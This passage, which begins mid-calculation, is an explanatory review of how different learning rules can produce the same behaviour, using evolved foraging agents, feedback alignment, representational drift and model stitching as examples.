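- 0.014, 0.035 and 0.252 with the other rule, which now predicts 0.247.

After many different foods, both have weights of −1, 0 and 1.

The agents need a variety of foods to learn the same weights. If they ate only this one food, the delta rule would end with weights of about 0.13, 0.32 and 0.57, and the other rule with 0.04, 0.10 and 0.71. Both sets predict 0.7 exactly, but neither gives the correct values for the ingredients, so the agents would disagree when they met a new food.

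*Minimum weight norm models do not always generalize well for over-parameterized problems* (2018) derives the general result for linear regression with more weights than independent examples. In that case, multiplying the updates by a matrix is guaranteed to preserve the usual end point only if the matrix multiplies every weight's change by the same number. In the example, three foods are enough to avoid this problem if none of them is a weighted combination of the other two.

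Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, show that a very wide range of rules can take this general form. They consider any rule that reduces a loss, a single number that measures how badly a system performs. Let q be the direction in which the loss falls most steeply and g the change that the rule makes. If the steps are small and the loss falls, g and q must be less than a right angle apart, so q·g is positive. Shoji and colleagues then construct the matrix

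M = qqᵀ/(q·g) + u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ + …

where qqᵀ is the matrix formed by multiplying every entry of q by every other, and the u's are independent directions at right angles to g. Multiplying M by g gives q, because the u terms contribute nothing. M is also positive-definite, and so is the matrix that undoes it. The rule's change g is therefore a positive-definite matrix times the direction of steepest descent.

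The result also covers rules that sometimes increase the loss, as long as it falls over some longer period. Shoji and colleagues illustrate this with a network that learns to classify handwritten digits by feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random connections. The network's loss occasionally rose from one step to the next but fell on average.

Even so, successful rules may reach different weights. The proof for the foragers used a fixed matrix, but here the matrix can change at every step. A loss that keeps falling can also level off before it reaches its minimum. Most importantly, many systems have more than one minimum.

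Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) base their argument in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* on this last point. An optimiser is a learning rule in the sense used here, because it turns a network's errors into changes to its weights. They argue that with a bowl-shaped (convex) loss, the choice of optimiser affects only how fast the network learns. The one-food example shows that this holds only if the bowl has a single lowest point. If the bottom is flat, different rules can stop at different places on it.

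The loss of a network with several layers usually has many minima, and different optimisers can lead to different ones. Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three versions of a digit-recognition task in sequence, each with the pixels rearranged differently. They compared three optimisers, including AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight separately, and Shampoo, which also accounts for interactions between weights.

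They stopped training on each version when the network's test performance peaked. After training on all three versions, the networks trained with Shampoo performed best overall because they had forgotten less of the earlier ones. Their internal activity also varied along fewer independent directions, even when they had started from the same weights as the others. The networks were tiny, and Pascanu and colleagues describe such examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method, but the examples show that different learning rules can lead to different outcomes.

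Networks with several layers can also have the same input–output behaviour with different weights, like the circuit in which weights of 2 and 3 had the same effect as 1 and 6. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses this in deep linear networks, which pass signals through several layers of weights without any other processing. It warns that a change in some synapses may not be enough to infer that a network has learned something, or how it learned it.

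### Tasks that need only part of the answer

Two rules can also produce very different weights and still lead to the same decisions. The clearest example among the foragers is the rule Δwᵢ = ηxᵢR, or "input times reward". Giannakakis and colleagues added a penalty on unnecessary coefficients and found this rule in agents whose plastic network passed on only the sign of its estimate.

This rule has no error term, so nothing in it stops the weights from growing. It works because of what happens on average. The amounts of the ingredients are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The average of such a number squared is 1/3, and the average of two different ones multiplied together is 1/4. The average of xᵢR is therefore

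vᵢ/3 + (sum of the other values)/4 = vᵢ/12 + (sum of all values)/4

The true values add up to zero, so the last term vanishes and the average is vᵢ/12. In the example, each food changes the three weights by an average of −1/12, 0 and 1/12 times the learning rate. The researchers report that the weights grow without limit. This calculation, which follows from their equations, gives the direction and speed of that growth.

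A single food can move a weight in the wrong direction. For example, the food worth 0.7 adds 0.014 to the first weight, although the first ingredient is poisonous. This randomness matters less over many foods, because the average change adds up in proportion to the number of foods, while the random part grows only with the square root of that number. For an agent that starts at zero and subtracts the average weight, the third weight is about 0.83 after 100 foods, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The angle between the list of weights and the list of true values is typically about 5 degrees after 100 foods and 1.6 degrees after 1,000.

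After 1,200 foods, the weights are about −10, 0 and 10. The agent then estimates the value of the food worth 0.7 as about 7, while an agent with the delta rule estimates it correctly. Both estimates are positive, so both agents eat it. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number never changes the sign of the output, so the two agents disagree only about foods whose value is close to zero.

The calculation assumes that an agent eats foods at random. A good forager is selective, but selection makes little difference to the result. If the agent eats only good food, the average change becomes vᵢ/12 plus a constant that is the same for every ingredient. With three ingredients, the changes are 1/12, 2/12 and 3/12 times the learning rate. Subtracting their average leaves −1/12, 0 and 1/12, as before.

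The match between the two rules depends on the environment in other ways, however.

Suppose the values are −1, 0 and 2, which do not add up to zero. Without subtraction, "input times reward" changes the weights by an average of 0.17, 0.25 and 0.42 times the learning rate, so even the poison, with its value of −1, gets a positive weight. The agent would then eat a food with amounts of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, even though it is worth −0.5.

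The rule can only add enough to outweigh errors in the starting weights, not correct them. With a learning rate of 0.1, the third weight takes about 600 foods to grow by 5. A learning rate of 10 would reduce this to about six foods, though the direction would still be rough. Such a high rate does no harm in the long run if only the sign matters, whereas the delta rule can overshoot in this example once its learning rate exceeds 2/3.

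If the values reverse after 1,200 foods, "input times reward" needs about 1,200 more foods to bring the weights back to zero. The delta rule, with the same learning rate of 0.1, needs about 83 foods, because its steps are larger when its errors are larger.

Agents with these two rules would therefore make nearly the same choices late in life in a stable world, but not early in life or soon after a reversal.

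### One effective rule behind several theories

In theories of vision, researchers with quite different aims arrived at the same kind of rule. Many cells in the primary visual cortex respond best to an edge with a particular orientation in a small part of the visual field. This preferred pattern is the cell's receptive field. Some theories explain these receptive fields by a goal, such as representing images with as few active cells as possible (sparse coding) or as statistically independent components. Others start from plasticity rules based on measurements of synapses.

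Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, show that for a single neuron these theories share one form:

Δw ∝ x f(w·x)

Here u = w·x is the total input to the neuron. The neuron turns u into a firing rate g(u), and the plasticity rule turns that rate into a change in connection strength, h(g(u)). Learning depends only on the combination of g and h, f(u) = h(g(u)).

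For example, a neuron might fire only when its input exceeds 3 and learn in proportion to its firing. Another neuron might fire in proportion to its input and learn only when its firing exceeds 3. Both have the same f, so their weights change in the same way. Sparse coding, which combines a nonlinear neuron with a simple plasticity rule, is of the first type, and independent component analysis is of the second.

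The same redundancy appears in a model based on measurements from the cortex. The neuron's firing rate is a(u − θ) above a threshold θ, and a rate of y changes the synapses in proportion to y² − by. Putting these together gives

f(u) = a²(u − θ)(u − θ − b/a)

Brito and Gerstner point out that a and b matter only through their ratio, which sets the input at which weakening turns into strengthening. In the formula, doubling both also makes learning four times as fast, but dividing the learning rate by four would cancel this. Neither a nor b can therefore be determined from the weights alone, although a could be determined by recording the neuron's firing at known inputs.

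Different choices of f can produce similar receptive fields. Brito and Gerstner tested ten functions on small patches of natural images, processed so that neighbouring pixels were no longer correlated. Seven produced receptive fields for edges with a particular orientation, while a linear function and two symmetric ones did not. When they reversed the sign of the seven, the neuron developed random patterns.

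The images explain most of this. The rule adjusts the weights w to maximise the average of F(w·x), where F is the integral of f. In natural images, an edge detector responds weakly to most patches and very strongly to a few. Many different choices of F give a high average for responses of this kind, so the averages peak at similar weights. Like the modified delta rules, these rules take different steps towards a common end point, but here the end point depends on the statistics of the images.

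Receptive fields are therefore weak evidence for any one theory. Brito and Gerstner found some differences, such as shorter receptive fields in one version of sparse coding. But increasing the network from 50 to 1,000 neurons, or processing the images differently, had a larger effect than changing f.

### What would tell the rules apart

The kind of evidence that can separate two rules depends on why they give the same outcome.

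| Why the outcome is the same | What would separate the rules | Example from the foragers |
|---|---|---|
| Terms cancel | Nothing, as long as the cancellation remains | θ₈ = 0 and θ₈ = 4 |
| Terms always act together | New inputs or situations | Feedback on a rejected food |
| Different routes lead to the same weights | The course of learning | Weights after the first few meals |
| The task needs only part of the answer | A finer task | Predicting a food's value instead of choosing whether to eat it |

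A pair of rules can belong in more than one row. "Input times reward" and the delta rule behave differently on a finer task, but their weights also change differently during learning, and reversing the values would distinguish the two rules without changing the task.

There is good evidence that the course of learning can help identify the learning rule. *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020) examined 1,056 artificial networks trained on several tasks. Summary statistics of their weights or activity during training reliably identified the learning rule each network had used. Activity statistics were more robust than weight statistics when the measurements were noisy or covered only some of the units. The paper suggests recording several hundred neurons repeatedly over a long period of learning. However, according to Mehta and colleagues, the method chose between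 only four classes of rule. That is much easier than finding the right coefficients in a general formula, where many rules with similar coefficients produce almost the same course of learning.

This kind of test would be easy to run on the 20 moving agents of Giannakakis and colleagues. The researchers could extract each agent's plastic network, give all 20 networks the same starting weights and the same series of foods, and compare the weights after every meal. If the weights stayed identical, the learning rules would differ only in terms that have no effect or in how they learn from foods outside the series. If the weights diverged and then converged, the rules would differ only in the route they take to the same weights. Any lasting difference in the weights would have to be one that the motor networks could tolerate.

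## How a flexible readout makes inverted signals usable

Many of the moving agents in the 2023 experiment foraged well even though their weights ran opposite to the true ingredient values. According to Giannakakis and colleagues, their motor networks had evolved to steer them toward food that produced a negative signal. A stationary agent with the same weights would have scored very badly, since its score depended on the output itself.

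The part of a system that turns an internal signal into behaviour is its readout. In the moving agents, this is the motor network.

### The mirror rule

The delta rule cannot produce inverted weights in a stable world, because it moves the weights towards the true values. A small change to it can. Compare

Δwᵢ = ηxᵢ(R − y)

Δwᵢ = −ηxᵢ(R + y)

The first rule is the delta rule, and the second learns the negatives of the true values. Suppose one agent uses each rule, and the second agent's weights start as exact negatives of the first's. If the first agent's output for a food is y, the second's is −y. Substituting −y into the second rule gives a weight change of −ηxᵢ(R − y), which is the negative of the first agent's change. The two sets of weights therefore remain negatives of each other after every meal.

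The table shows how both agents process the food worth 0.7 (amounts of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9). Both agents start with weights of zero, use a learning rate of 0.1 and subtract the average weight after each update.

| | Delta rule | Mirror rule |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the first encounter | 0 | 0 |
| Weights after eating | −0.023, −0.002, 0.026 | 0.023, 0.002, −0.026 |
| Output for the same food next time | 0.017 | −0.017 |
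| Weights after many different foods | −1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Output for the same food by then | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Output for a poisonous food worth −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| The motor network should approach food when the output is | positive | negative |

In the eight-coefficient formula, the two rules differ only in the sign of θ₃, which is 1 in the delta rule and −1 in its mirror. θ₅ is −1 in both. Every other rule that the formula can express also has a mirror. Reversing the output reverses the four terms that contain y, so only the coefficients of the other four terms (θ₃, θ₄, θ₇ and θ₈) need to change sign.

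A complete mirror agent also needs reversed starting weights and a reversed sign on the 30 connections that carry the signal into the first layer of the motor network. It would then make exactly the same movements as the original agent throughout its life. Selection acts only on fitness, so it cannot favour one over the other.

Some reversals don't work, such as changing the sign of the whole delta rule to −ηxᵢ(R − y), which moves the weights away from the true values. Without subtraction, the prediction error of an agent that kept eating the food in the table would grow by 11% with each meal.

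### Rescaled signals and the general case

The mirror rule belongs to a larger family:

Δwᵢ = ηxᵢ(cR − y)

This is the delta rule with the reward multiplied by a constant c, so it learns c times the true values. Setting c to −1 gives the mirror rule with the same learning rate. The table shows four members of the family after dividing by the largest coefficient, as in the published results.

| c | θ₃ | θ₅ | Weights learned | Output for the food worth 0.7 |
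|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1, 0, 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | −2, 0, 2 | 1.4 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1, 0, −1 | −0.7 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | −0.35 |

With a suitable motor network, any of these four rules would support good foraging, though someone comparing only their coefficients could easily think they were unrelated. The exception in the family is the rule with c = 0, which shrinks the weights towards zero, and the agent learns nothing from it.

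The general fact is simple. Let s be a signal, g the readout that turns it into behaviour, and T any invertible transformation, meaning one that can be undone exactly. If the readout receives T(s) instead of s, it can first undo the transformation and then proceed as before:

g(T⁻¹(T(s))) = g(s)

The behaviour is the same for every input. T could reverse the signal, rescale it, add a constant or cube it. With several signals, T could also shuffle or mix them, as long as the originals can still be recovered.

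This works only if the readout can undo T. The motor network can easily reverse or rescale a signal, because this only requires adjusting 30 connections. A small network might be unable to undo a more complicated transformation, or the outer search might never find the right adjustment.

No readout can restore information that the signal has lost. If the plastic network passed on the size of its estimate but not the sign, foods worth 0.7 and −0.7 would both produce 0.7, and the motor network could not distinguish them. However, losing the exact value does no harm if the agent only has to choose between eating and leaving.

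### What has to stay consistent

Giannakakis and colleagues suggest that selection can favour any plasticity rule that produces "consistent information" about the value of food. Signals are consistent in this sense if the same action is appropriate each time a given agent's readout receives the same signal, even if the signals differ between agents or have the wrong sign.

The motor network stays fixed during an agent's life, so it cannot adapt if the meaning of the signal changes. If the output switched from upright to inverted halfway through the agent's life, the agent would start seeking poison.

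The weights may have to change for a signal to keep the same meaning. When the ingredient values reverse, an inverted agent has to change its weights from 1, 0 and −1 to −1, 0 and 1 so that good food still produces a negative output. With the old weights, good food would produce a positive output.

If the readout responds only to the sign of the signal, the signal's scale can also change, as it does under the rule "input times reward".

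### What an inverted signal represents

The philosopher David Lewis analysed a similar situation in *Convention* (1969). In the simplest version of his signalling game, a sender observes which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Both benefit if the act suits the state. For the foragers, the states are good food and poison, the signals are positive and negative outputs, and the acts are eating and leaving.

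The sender and the receiver each have four possible strategies, which makes 16 pairings. If the two states are equally common, the pairings fall into three groups:

- Two always succeed. Either a positive signal goes with good food and the receiver eats when it is positive, or a negative signal goes with good food and the receiver eats when it is negative.
- Two always fail, because they combine the sender from one successful pairing with the receiver from the other.
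- Twelve succeed half the time, because the sender always sends the same signal, the receiver always does the same thing, or both.

The two successful pairings work equally well, and which one a population ends up with depends on its history. The same is true of upright and inverted foragers.

If we interpret a signal by what it correlates with, an output of −0.7 in an inverted agent represents food worth 0.7, because it regularly accompanies such food. If we interpret the signal by how the readout uses it, the output represents good food, because the motor network responds by approaching the food, which benefits the agent only if the food is good. On either approach, it would be a mistake to read the output literally, as a prediction that the food is worth −0.7.

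Interpreting a signal by how it is used can give a different result from interpreting it by what it correlates with. The size of the output correlates with how good the food is, but if the motor network responds only to the sign, the signal's use gives it a coarser content, "good" or "bad". The two approaches can also differ on what counts as a mistake. A newborn inverted agent with random weights might output −0.7 for poison and approach it. Judged by its use, the signal has misrepresented the poison as good food, but it is harder to call this an error on the basis of correlation, because the agent's outputs are not yet reliably related to value.

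The correlation can be calculated from the plastic network and the foods alone, but establishing how the agent uses the signal requires changing the signal and observing what the agent does.

### Swapping parts between agents

If motor networks adapt to the particular signals they receive, they should do worse with signals from another agent's plastic network. Giannakakis and colleagues tested this in 2024 by taking the best agent from each of 20 runs and combining its motor network with the plastic networks and learning rules of the other 19.

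They tested each original and each mixed agent in 100 environments. For every motor network, they compared its average fitness when paired with its own plastic network to its average with the 19 others. A paired t-test gave a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if swapping had no effect on average.

The researchers repeated the test on several variants. Some agents passed on a number, some passed on only one of two values, and some passed on a number squeezed by an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve whose steepness could evolve.

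| Output of the plastic network | Weight normalisation | Penalty on coefficients | Result of swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Subtraction | No | Lower fitness, p = 0.00087 |
| Two values | Subtraction | No | No significant difference, p = 0.1457 |
| Number | Subtraction | Yes | Lower fitness, no p-value given |
| Two values | Subtraction | Yes | No significant reduction, no p-value given |
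| Number | Constant total size | Yes | Lower fitness, p = 0.0003 |
| Two values | Constant total size | Yes | No significant reduction, p = 0.067 |
| Sigmoid | Subtraction | Not stated | Lower fitness, p = 0.00098 |
| Sigmoid | Constant total size | Not stated | No significant difference, p = 0.267 |

The results for agents that passed on a number are good evidence of co-adaptation. Inverted signals are unlikely to be the cause, because the learned weights in the first of these groups correlated strongly and positively with the true values. But correlation doesn't measure scale, and a motor network that had evolved with outputs between −1 and 1 might respond badly to outputs ten times as large. The networks may also have learned at different speeds.

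The researchers suspect that the sigmoid agents' motor networks had adapted to the steepness of their own curves. The curves varied more among the agents that normalised by subtraction, and these were the ones that performed worse after swapping. The researchers suggest that some of the mixed agents failed completely and lowered the average.

Agents with similar learning rules did not always have interchangeable parts. With the penalty and normalisation by subtraction, most agents that passed on a number had something close to the delta rule, but swapping parts still reduced their fitness. Without the penalty, the rules of the two-valued agents varied widely, yet swapping parts made no significant difference.

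Giannakakis and colleagues conclude that the two-valued agents perform equally well with each other's learning rules, but the tests do not establish this. A p-value of 0.1457 means that, if there were no true difference, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about one test in seven. That is too often to rule out chance, but the result is not evidence that the true difference is zero.

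With 20 pairs, this p-value corresponds to a difference of about 1.5 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval includes zero, but also a difference more than twice as large as the one measured. The p-value of 0.067 is even closer to the usual threshold of 0.05.

It is also unclear how much the type of output matters. In the first pair of tests, the fitness loss for agents that passed on a number was about 3.9 standard errors. If the two-valued agents also lost fitness and the standard errors were equal, the two losses would differ by only about 1.7 standard errors of that difference, which would not be significant at the usual threshold. To show that two-valued agents are more interchangeable, the researchers would need to compare the losses directly.

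To show that the parts are interchangeable, researchers could decide in advance what loss would be too small to matter, such as 5% of fitness, and then check whether the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below that threshold. Evolving more agents would make the interval narrower. Testing the same 20 agents in more environments would help less, because it would not reduce the variation between agents.

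### Feedback alignment

The outer search adapts the foragers' readout over generations. In larger networks, a readout can adapt during training, and feedback alignment is the clearest example.

Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks with several layers, sends the output error back to the earlier layers, multiplying it by the same weights that carried the signal forwards. In a brain, this would require return connections that match the forward ones exactly, and neuroscientists have no evidence of such symmetry. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, replaced the matching weights with fixed random ones.

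A network with one hidden unit shows how this can work. The hidden unit computes h = w₀x and the output is y = wh. If e is the target minus the output, the updates are

Δw₀ = ηbex

Δw = ηeh

where b is the fixed feedback weight. Backpropagation would use w in place of b. Suppose that b is −1, the input and the target are both 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and both forward weights start at zero.

The first update changes w₀ to −0.1, so the hidden unit produces an inverted signal. The second update changes w to −0.01 because the error is positive and h is negative. The two negative weights multiply to give a positive output. As training continues, w₀ settles at about −1.3 and w at about −0.8, and the output reaches 1. If b were 1 instead, both weights would be positive and the output would be the same.

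The output weight has adapted to an inverted signal, as the motor network does in an inverted forager. This adaptation has given it the same sign as b, which makes the feedback useful for training the hidden unit.

Larger networks have many such weights, and random feedback usually starts at about 90 degrees to the signal that backpropagation would send, so it doesn't help at first. Lillicrap and colleagues found that the angle soon shrinks as the forward weights align with the feedback weights, although it never reaches zero. On a standard handwritten-digit recognition test, the average error was 2.1% with feedback alignment and 2.4% with backpropagation.

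Feedback alignment works less well in deeper networks. In *Meta-Learning Biologically Plausible Plasticity Rules with Random Feedback Pathways*, Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum (2023) trained a five-layer network on one digit at a time. With feedback alignment, the network began to learn effectively only after about 2,000 examples, much later than with backpropagation.

Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026), in *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, looked for the reason in image-recognition networks with four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across an image. The upper layers aligned with their feedback but the lower ones did not, and the updates covered only a few directions. An optimiser that strengthens the underused directions raised accuracy on a ten-category test from 59.5% to 69.5%.

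Even more elaborate remedies leave a gap with backpropagation. In *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied a variant that sends the output error straight to each layer. On a test with 100 categories, a 32-layer network reached 15.2% accuracy with fixed random feedback and 68.0% with backpropagation. Replacing the fixed feedback with small networks that learn during training raised accuracy from 15.2% to 50.5%. A large network may therefore have weights that work but that training with random feedback does not find.

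### Neural codes that drift

In some animals' brains, a readout receives a signal that changes over time. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* describes recordings from the posterior parietal cortex during a virtual navigation task that the animals had already learned. Over many days, the relationship between individual neurons' activity and behaviour kept changing, although the task did not. Neuroscientists call this representational drift.

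One possible explanation is that the drift changes the activity only in ways that don't affect the readout's output. For example, if a readout adds the activity of two neurons, a change from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3 leaves the total the same. The readout can then stay fixed even though each neuron has changed substantially.

Alternatively, the readout might adapt. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, show that the pattern of drift affects how well this works. The same overall change can come from many small shifts across the whole population or from abrupt jumps in a few cells at a time. An adaptive readout can remain more stable when the change comes from jumps. Intuitively, if one cell in a hundred changes abruptly, the readout can use the other 99 to work out what that cell's activity now means. They found that drift in the parietal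 and visual cortex does not match many small, normally distributed steps.

Haimerl and Machens (2025), in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, suggest a third proposal: much of the drift comes from changes in how easily cells fire, which requires no adaptation and no change in the synapses. In their simulations, a decoder trained under one set of conditions did poorly under others, but one trained across many days came close to the best possible performance. A researcher's decoder could therefore fail on a later day even though the brain's own readout never needed to change.

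Drift may result from degeneracy. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* summarises a theory in which a network has several equally good ways to represent the same information, and noisy Hebbian learning moves it from one to another. The evidence that neural codes drift is much stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of how behaviour stays stable.

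### Stitching networks together

A swap test can fail even if the two networks carry the same information. An inverted plastic network would lead an upright motor network to eat poison, but multiplying the signal by −1 would correct this. In AI research, model stitching allows for this kind of correction by joining the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another through a small extra layer. Researchers train only that layer, and if the combination performs about as well as the second network did on its own, they call the two networks compatible.

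*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds (2026)* reports that a single linear layer, with or without added constants, is often enough when networks have the same architecture, even if their initial random weights or kinds of training differed. Such a layer can reverse, rescale and mix signals, so this result fits the general argument about invertible transformations.

Stitching can also work between large image models trained on different data for different purposes, but it depends on how the extra layer is trained. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, joined the first two layers of one 24-layer model to the rest of another. Training the extra layer directly on an image-classification task gave 25.1% accuracy. When they first trained it to reproduce the second model's final internal signals, accuracy rose to 51.7%. A stitch may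 therefore fail only because training did not find a good connection.

The extra layer might also improve performance by learning part of the task. To check this, Mai and colleagues inserted the same kind of layer into each unstitched model. The stitched models did better than these controls, so the added capacity could not explain the whole improvement.

A successful stitch is also weaker evidence than it appears. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that networks can be compatible even if they use entirely different information. They trained one network to classify plain patches of colour and another to recognise greyscale digits. They stitched the colour network into the digit network, training and testing the connection only on colour patches, which contained no digits. The combined network scored 100% on the patches, compared with 99% for the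 digit network on its own task.

In another test, which closely resembles an inverted signal, Smith and colleagues cut a digit-recognition network in two and trained a connection between the halves with every label shifted by one. The second half then had to classify an image of a 0 as a 1, an image of a 1 as a 2, and so on. This worked well, especially in the later layers. Even random noise could replace the first half, as long as the noise formed a separate cluster for each category.

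Smith and colleagues suggest that stitching succeeds largely because the categories form distinct clusters, whatever information separates them. The connection only has to match each cluster to a category that the second network can produce. In the terms of Lewis's game, it can translate between existing conventions or create one that neither network had.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, developed a stricter test. For each training image, they adjust random noise until the first network represents it almost exactly as it represents the original. They then train the connection on these synthetic images to reproduce the second network's responses to them. If the two networks rely on the same features, the second network should also represent each synthetic image much as it represents the original. Otherwise,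 the second network's responses to the synthetic images will be misleading, and the connection will work badly on ordinary images.

Athanasiadis and colleagues applied both tests to a network that had learned to classify images by coloured pixels added as clues to the category. Ordinary stitching in the deeper layers gave this network a high similarity score with one trained on normal images, but under the stricter test the similarity quickly fell to chance. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights remained much more alike. The researchers studied only image classifiers, and they point out that nobody has an independent measure of functional similarity to check the result against.

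## What narrows the range of learning rules

Giannakakis and colleagues suspected that the moving agents' rules varied because the plastic network passed on both the size and the sign of its estimate, which was more information than the motor network needed.

In 2024, the researchers therefore tried several restrictions. They created a bottleneck by reducing the plastic network's output to two values, and added a penalty that pulled every coefficient of the learning rule towards zero. They also changed how the agents normalised their weights and how stationary agents scored points. The table shows the typical rule that evolved in each case, leaving out the learning rate. In the formulas, k is positive.

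| Agents | Output | Normalisation | Penalty | Typical rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Number | Subtraction | No | No visible pattern |
| Moving | Two values | Subtraction | No | θ₃ close to 1, the rest varied |
| Moving | Number | Subtraction | Yes | x(R − y), the delta rule |
| Moving | Two values | Subtraction | Yes | xR, "input times reward" |
| Moving | Number | Constant total size | Yes | xR − ky |
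| Moving | Two values | Constant total size | Yes | xR − ky, with a small k |
| Stationary, scored on predictions | Number | Constant total size | Yes | x(R − y), the delta rule |
| Stationary, scored on choices | Number | Constant total size | Yes | xR − ky, with a slight −xy term |

### Reducing the output to two values

The bottleneck restricted the plastic network's output to 1 if the weighted sum was zero or more, and −1 otherwise. With this restriction, the coefficient θ₃, which multiplies the product of input and reward, was consistently positive and close to 1. The other coefficients still varied considerably.

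The equations may explain why. In a simple example, an agent eats food at random in a world with three ingredients worth −1, 0 and 1, and learns by the rule Δwᵢ = ηxᵢ(θ₃R + θ₅y). If we ignore the learning rate, the reward term raises the third weight by an average of θ₃/12 per food. The output term changes it by an average of θ₅/6 if the weights are proportional to the true values, and by −θ₅/6 if they are exactly reversed, which makes every output wrong.

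The third weight moves in the right direction in both cases as long as θ₅ lies between −θ₃/2 and θ₃/2. The coefficients θ₁ and θ₇ have no effect on average, and the other four have no effect at all. So θ₃ has to be large and positive, but the rest have room to vary.

The delta rule lies outside this range because its θ₅ is −θ₃. With a two-valued output, its second term would pull the third weight back twice as fast as the first term raised it. The weights would stay close to zero, where a single meal can change their order.

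The bottleneck also removed information from the learning rule, which uses the same output y as the motor network, and this complicates the interpretation. With only the sign of y, the rule could no longer compute the size of its prediction error, and this alone might have changed its form. A cleaner experiment would send only the sign to the motor network but give the learning rule the full value.

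The bottleneck also does not explain why θ₃ was always positive. Giannakakis and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that a motor network can interpret two values either way round, so an agent could learn to approach food marked as bad. Such an agent would usually have a negative θ₃. The 2024 curriculum, which began with correct weights, probably prevented this. However, the 2023 paper describes no curriculum, and θ₃ was still positive in every run.

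### Does the bottleneck improve foraging?

In new environments, the best agents with a two-valued output had an average fitness of 287, compared with 137 for those with a numerical output. But in 2023, the two kinds of agent had performed equally well.

The 2023 comparison followed fitness as the populations evolved, while the 2024 figures come from new environments. The 2023 paper doesn't mention the energy limit that could immobilise the 2024 agents. Giannakakis and colleagues report that some 2024 agents of both kinds ate too much poison early in life and ended with a fitness near zero.

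A numerical output may make these early failures more likely. With three ingredients and the noisy starting weights of the last curriculum stage, a newborn agent's output would typically have a magnitude of about 5, compared with about 0.4 for the true value of a food. The motor network would have to handle signals that shrink more than tenfold as the agent learns, whereas a two-valued signal is always 1 or −1. Nobody has tested this explanation, but running the 2024 agents without the energy limit would show how much of the gap comes from early failures.

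The bottleneck made the agents' parts more interchangeable. Swapping plastic networks lowered fitness by an average of 50.52 points (37%) in the agents with numerical outputs, but by only 6.65 points (2%) in the two-valued agents. These losses and the published p-values imply standard errors of about 13 and 4, so the two losses differ by about 3.2 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance.

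### Penalising the coefficients

Regularisation is any addition to training that favours some solutions, usually simpler ones, over others that perform equally well. Giannakakis and colleagues used an L1 penalty, moving every coefficient 0.05 closer to zero after each generation.

The penalty was not part of an agent's fitness. A coefficient could stay away from zero only if selection kept favouring agents in which mutation had pushed it away from zero again. Mutations had a standard deviation of 0.1, so a coefficient with no effect on fitness would typically stay within 0.1 or 0.2 of zero. For these coefficients, the penalty therefore has roughly the same effect as setting them to zero before comparing rules.

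With the penalty, most agents with a numerical output evolved the delta rule, and their average fitness rose slightly. Agents with a two-valued output evolved "input times reward", which sets θ₅ to zero, the simplest value in the workable range.

Simplicity does not fully explain the delta rule, however. Rescaled and inverted versions of it, x(cR − y), can also support good foraging. With θ₅ at −1, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to 2 if c is 1 but only 1.5 if c is 0.5 or −0.5, so the penalty alone would favour a c closer to zero.

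In addition to the penalty, the order in which the agents were given their tasks may again have affected which rule evolved. An agent born with correct weights keeps them if c is 1. If c is 0.5, its weights shrink by half as it learns, and its motor network has to adapt to the change.

### Normalisation and the output curve

Keeping the total size of the weights constant removed the −xy term from the rule of the moving agents with numerical outputs. In the delta rule, that term stops the weights from growing past the true values, but it is unnecessary if normalisation already fixes their total size. The −ky term (negative θ₆) appeared instead, probably as a substitute for subtraction.

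These agents were about as fit as those that subtracted the average. The two-valued agents' weights now stayed small instead of growing without limit, and the agents remained fairly fit. Unlimited growth was therefore a by-product of the earlier set-up, and the agents did not need it.

Giannakakis and colleagues also let evolution choose how much information the plastic network passed on. They sent its weighted sum, s, through the curve

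g(s) = 2/(1 + e^(−αs)) − 1

where α sets the steepness and could evolve. For a sum of 0.7, the output is 0.34 if α is 1 and 0.998 if α is 10. A small α gives an almost proportional output, and a very large one gives only 1 or −1.

The researchers evolved 40 populations, half with each kind of normalisation. Most ended with rules like those of the two-valued agents and fairly steep curves, although nothing forced them to discard the size of the estimate. The curves were steeper and more similar among agents that kept the total size of their weights constant.

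This difference may arise because the output in the formula depends on α only through the product αs, so doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling α. Under subtraction, the weights can grow until even a gentle curve acts like a step, which leaves α free to vary. If the total size of the weights is fixed, only a large α can produce a step.

### What a regularised rule can establish

Giannakakis and colleagues argue that regularisation yields minimal rules that researchers can interpret and analyse mathematically. Their results support this insofar as the remaining terms are easy to explain and the discarded ones were not needed for the task, since the penalised agents foraged at least as well as the others.

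The penalty acts during evolution, so it changes which agents emerge. If many rules work equally well, selection favours the one penalised least. The unpenalised agents may therefore have used different rules, rather than more cluttered versions of the same ones.

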